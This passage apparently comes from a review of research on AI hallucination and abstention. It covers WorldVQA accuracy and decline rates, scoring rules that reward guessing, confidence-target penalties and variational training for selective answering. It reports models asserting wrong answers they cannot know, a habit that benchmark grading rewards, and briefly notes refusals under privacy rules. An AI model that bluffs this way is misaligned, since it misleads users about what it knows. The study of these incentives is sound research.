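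*WorldVQA* (Zhou, Shao and colleagues, 2026) also counts the three outcomes separately, for questions about images. The answer to each of its 3,500 questions is just the name of what a picture shows, such as a bird, a temple or a film, so they test recognition and not the recall of further facts. A generic answer such as "flower" counts as wrong if the question calls for the species. The last two columns below are calculated from the published shares.

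| Model | Right | Declined | Non-right answers asserted | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 47.4% | 0.6% | 99% | −5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 46.3% | 2.1% | 96% | −5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 36.8% | 3.4% | 95% | −23 |
| GPT-5.2 | 28.0% | 5.4% | 93% | −39 |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.5% | 16.3% | 78% | −35 |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 23.5% | 0.0% | 100% | −53 |

GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-VL were about equally accurate, but only GPT-5.1 declined to answer a noticeable share of the questions. GPT-5.2 improved on GPT-5.1 in accuracy but had a worse balance of right and wrong answers, because it declined less often.

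These rates are not comparable with those from AA-Omniscience. The WorldVQA prompt asks for as much detail as possible and doesn't invite the model to decline. Zhou and colleagues also removed questions that all five of their reference models got right, which lowers every model's accuracy. Moonshot AI, which carried out the study, develops Kimi.

Zhou and colleagues rank the models by an F-score that does little to discourage guessing, although it is meant to discourage both guessing and needless refusal. The published score simplifies to $F = 2c/(N+n)$ for $c$ right answers, $N$ questions and $n$ attempts, so one more guess raises it on average whenever the chance of being right is above $F/2$. GPT-5.1 has an F-score of 27%, so its score would gain from any guess with more than about a 13% chance of being right.

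### What a refusal can hide

An abstention rate measures how often a model declines, not whether it could have answered. If the decliner in the invented example knew the answers to 20 of the 30 questions it declined, it would know more than the guesser, but the table would look the same. LLaVA could have answered some of the PathVQA questions it refused.

Models also decline for reasons unrelated to certainty. WorldVQA includes pictures of well-known people, and several commercial models refused to name so many of them that Zhou and colleagues left this category out of the overall results. They attribute the refusals to privacy and safety rules. A model that follows such a rule may still recognise the person.

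The wrong answers are equally hard to interpret. Jackson and colleagues describe the hallucination rate as the likelihood of a wrong answer when the model lacks the knowledge to give the right one. But they test each question only once, so the rate also includes some errors on questions the model has the knowledge to answer. Separating these from errors due to ignorance would take repeated tests like those in *HACK*.

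### Why ordinary grading favours a guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, offers a two-part explanation for why models so rarely admit ignorance. Each part covers one stage of training.

In the first stage, a model learns to imitate a large body of text. The researchers prove that it will then produce some errors even if the text contains none. A model that generates statements can also be used to judge them, by calling a statement valid if its probability is above a threshold. Their bound links the two tasks:

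$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{judge}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the share of generated statements that are false, and $\text{err}_{\text{judge}}$ is the error rate of the judgements on an even mix of valid and false statements. $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of plausible statements that are valid and false, and $\delta$ measures miscalibration, which they argue is small at this stage. A person's birthday has 364 wrong dates for every right one, so $|V|/|E|$ is tiny. If the training text has no pattern that would help predict a birthday, the model can't judge dates it hasn't learned, and it will also generate false ones. In a related result, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

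Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" in these cases. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual benchmarks discourage this. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns none, a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, while an abstention earns nothing. Developers who tune models to do well on such tests will therefore favour models that guess. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only partial credit.

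They propose to add a confidence target $t$ to each question, along with the penalty for a wrong answer. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, answering is worth on average

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero exactly when $p > t$. At a target of 0.75 the penalty is 3 points. (The paper gives 2, which doesn't match its own formula.) A model that is 80% sure of the year a bridge opened should answer, for an average gain of 0.2 points. One that is 60% sure would lose 0.6 points on average and should decline. With this penalty, the guesser in the invented example would score −60 and the decliner 30.

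*Reliable Visual Question Answering* (2022) had already penalised wrong answers to image questions, with penalties of 1, 10 or 100. Kalai and colleagues add that the prompt should state the confidence target and that the main benchmarks should adopt this approach. AA-Omniscience has a penalty of 1 point, which makes answering worthwhile above 50% confidence, but its instruction to answer only when confident, as Jackson and colleagues describe it, doesn't state that threshold.

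The arithmetic behind the incentive argument is hard to dispute, but it is less clear how much of models' behaviour the argument explains, because the paper doesn't compare models trained under different grading rules. In Madhusudhan and colleagues' tests, models could decline more sensibly when warned that errors would be penalised, which fits the argument well. The incentive paper acknowledges that "right", "wrong" and "I don't know" are too few categories. A grader should arguably treat a date that is one year off differently from one that is a century off, and a model can also hedge or ask a question back.

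Better grading also can't help when a model's confidence is misplaced. A model that gives "St Mary" a probability of 0.9 for every village church will still answer when instructed to do so only if its confidence is above 0.75.

### Training for selective answering

Wieczorek, Daun and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Visual Question Answering for Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction*, try to improve the confidence itself. Ordinary training finds one value for each of a model's weights. Variational training finds a mean and a variance for each, and so a whole distribution $q$ over possible weights $\theta$. It minimises

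$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{q(\theta)}\bigl[\bar\ell(\theta)\bigr] + \mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta)\bigr)$$

The first term is the average training error $\bar\ell$ of models drawn from $q$, multiplied by a constant $\lambda$. The second keeps $q$ close to a distribution $p$ chosen in advance. To answer a question, the system draws 64 sets of weights, runs the model with each and averages the probabilities. This takes less computation than training many separate models, which it replaces.

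The system decides whether to answer by subtracting the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the chosen answer's probability from its mean $\mu$:

$$g = \mu - \sigma$$

Suppose two answers both have a mean probability of 0.9, but the standard deviation is 0.02 for the first and 0.20 for the second. Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean gives scores of 0.88 and 0.70, so a threshold of 0.8 accepts only the first answer.

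The researchers tested this on ViLT and BEiT-3, older models that choose from a list of 3,129 answers instead of writing their own. The table shows results for the large version of BEiT-3 on VQAv2.

| Training | Runs per question | Accuracy | Coverage at 1% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 78.6% | 32.2% |
| Ordinary, with parts of the model randomly switched off | 64 | 78.4% | 34.5% |
| Variational, mean weights only | 1 | 79.0% | 35.4% |
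| Variational, sampled weights | 64 | 78.9% | 37.1% |

Accuracy hardly changed, so the gain comes almost entirely from ranking the answers better. Most of the gain needs no extra runs, because the mean weights alone gave 35.4% coverage. Subtracting the standard deviation added about one point. On a visual reasoning task, however, the mean weights did worse than ordinary training (31% coverage against 41%), while sampling raised coverage to 49%. Three ordinarily trained models combined reached 37.0% coverage on VQAv2, about the same as the variational model, but required training three models.

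*Improving Audio Question Answering with Variational Inference* (2026) reports that variational training also raised coverage at 5% risk on audio questions, from 41.8% to 58.4%, with eight sets of sampled weights.

Even with these gains, the large BEiT-3 model declined most questions when limited to one error in a hundred. A perfect ranking would have let it answer about 80% of them. Wieczorek and colleagues acknowledge that overconfidence remains a problem. They tested only how well the method predicts errors, so their results don't show whether it picks out questions where the model lacks the fact or those where the picture is unclear.
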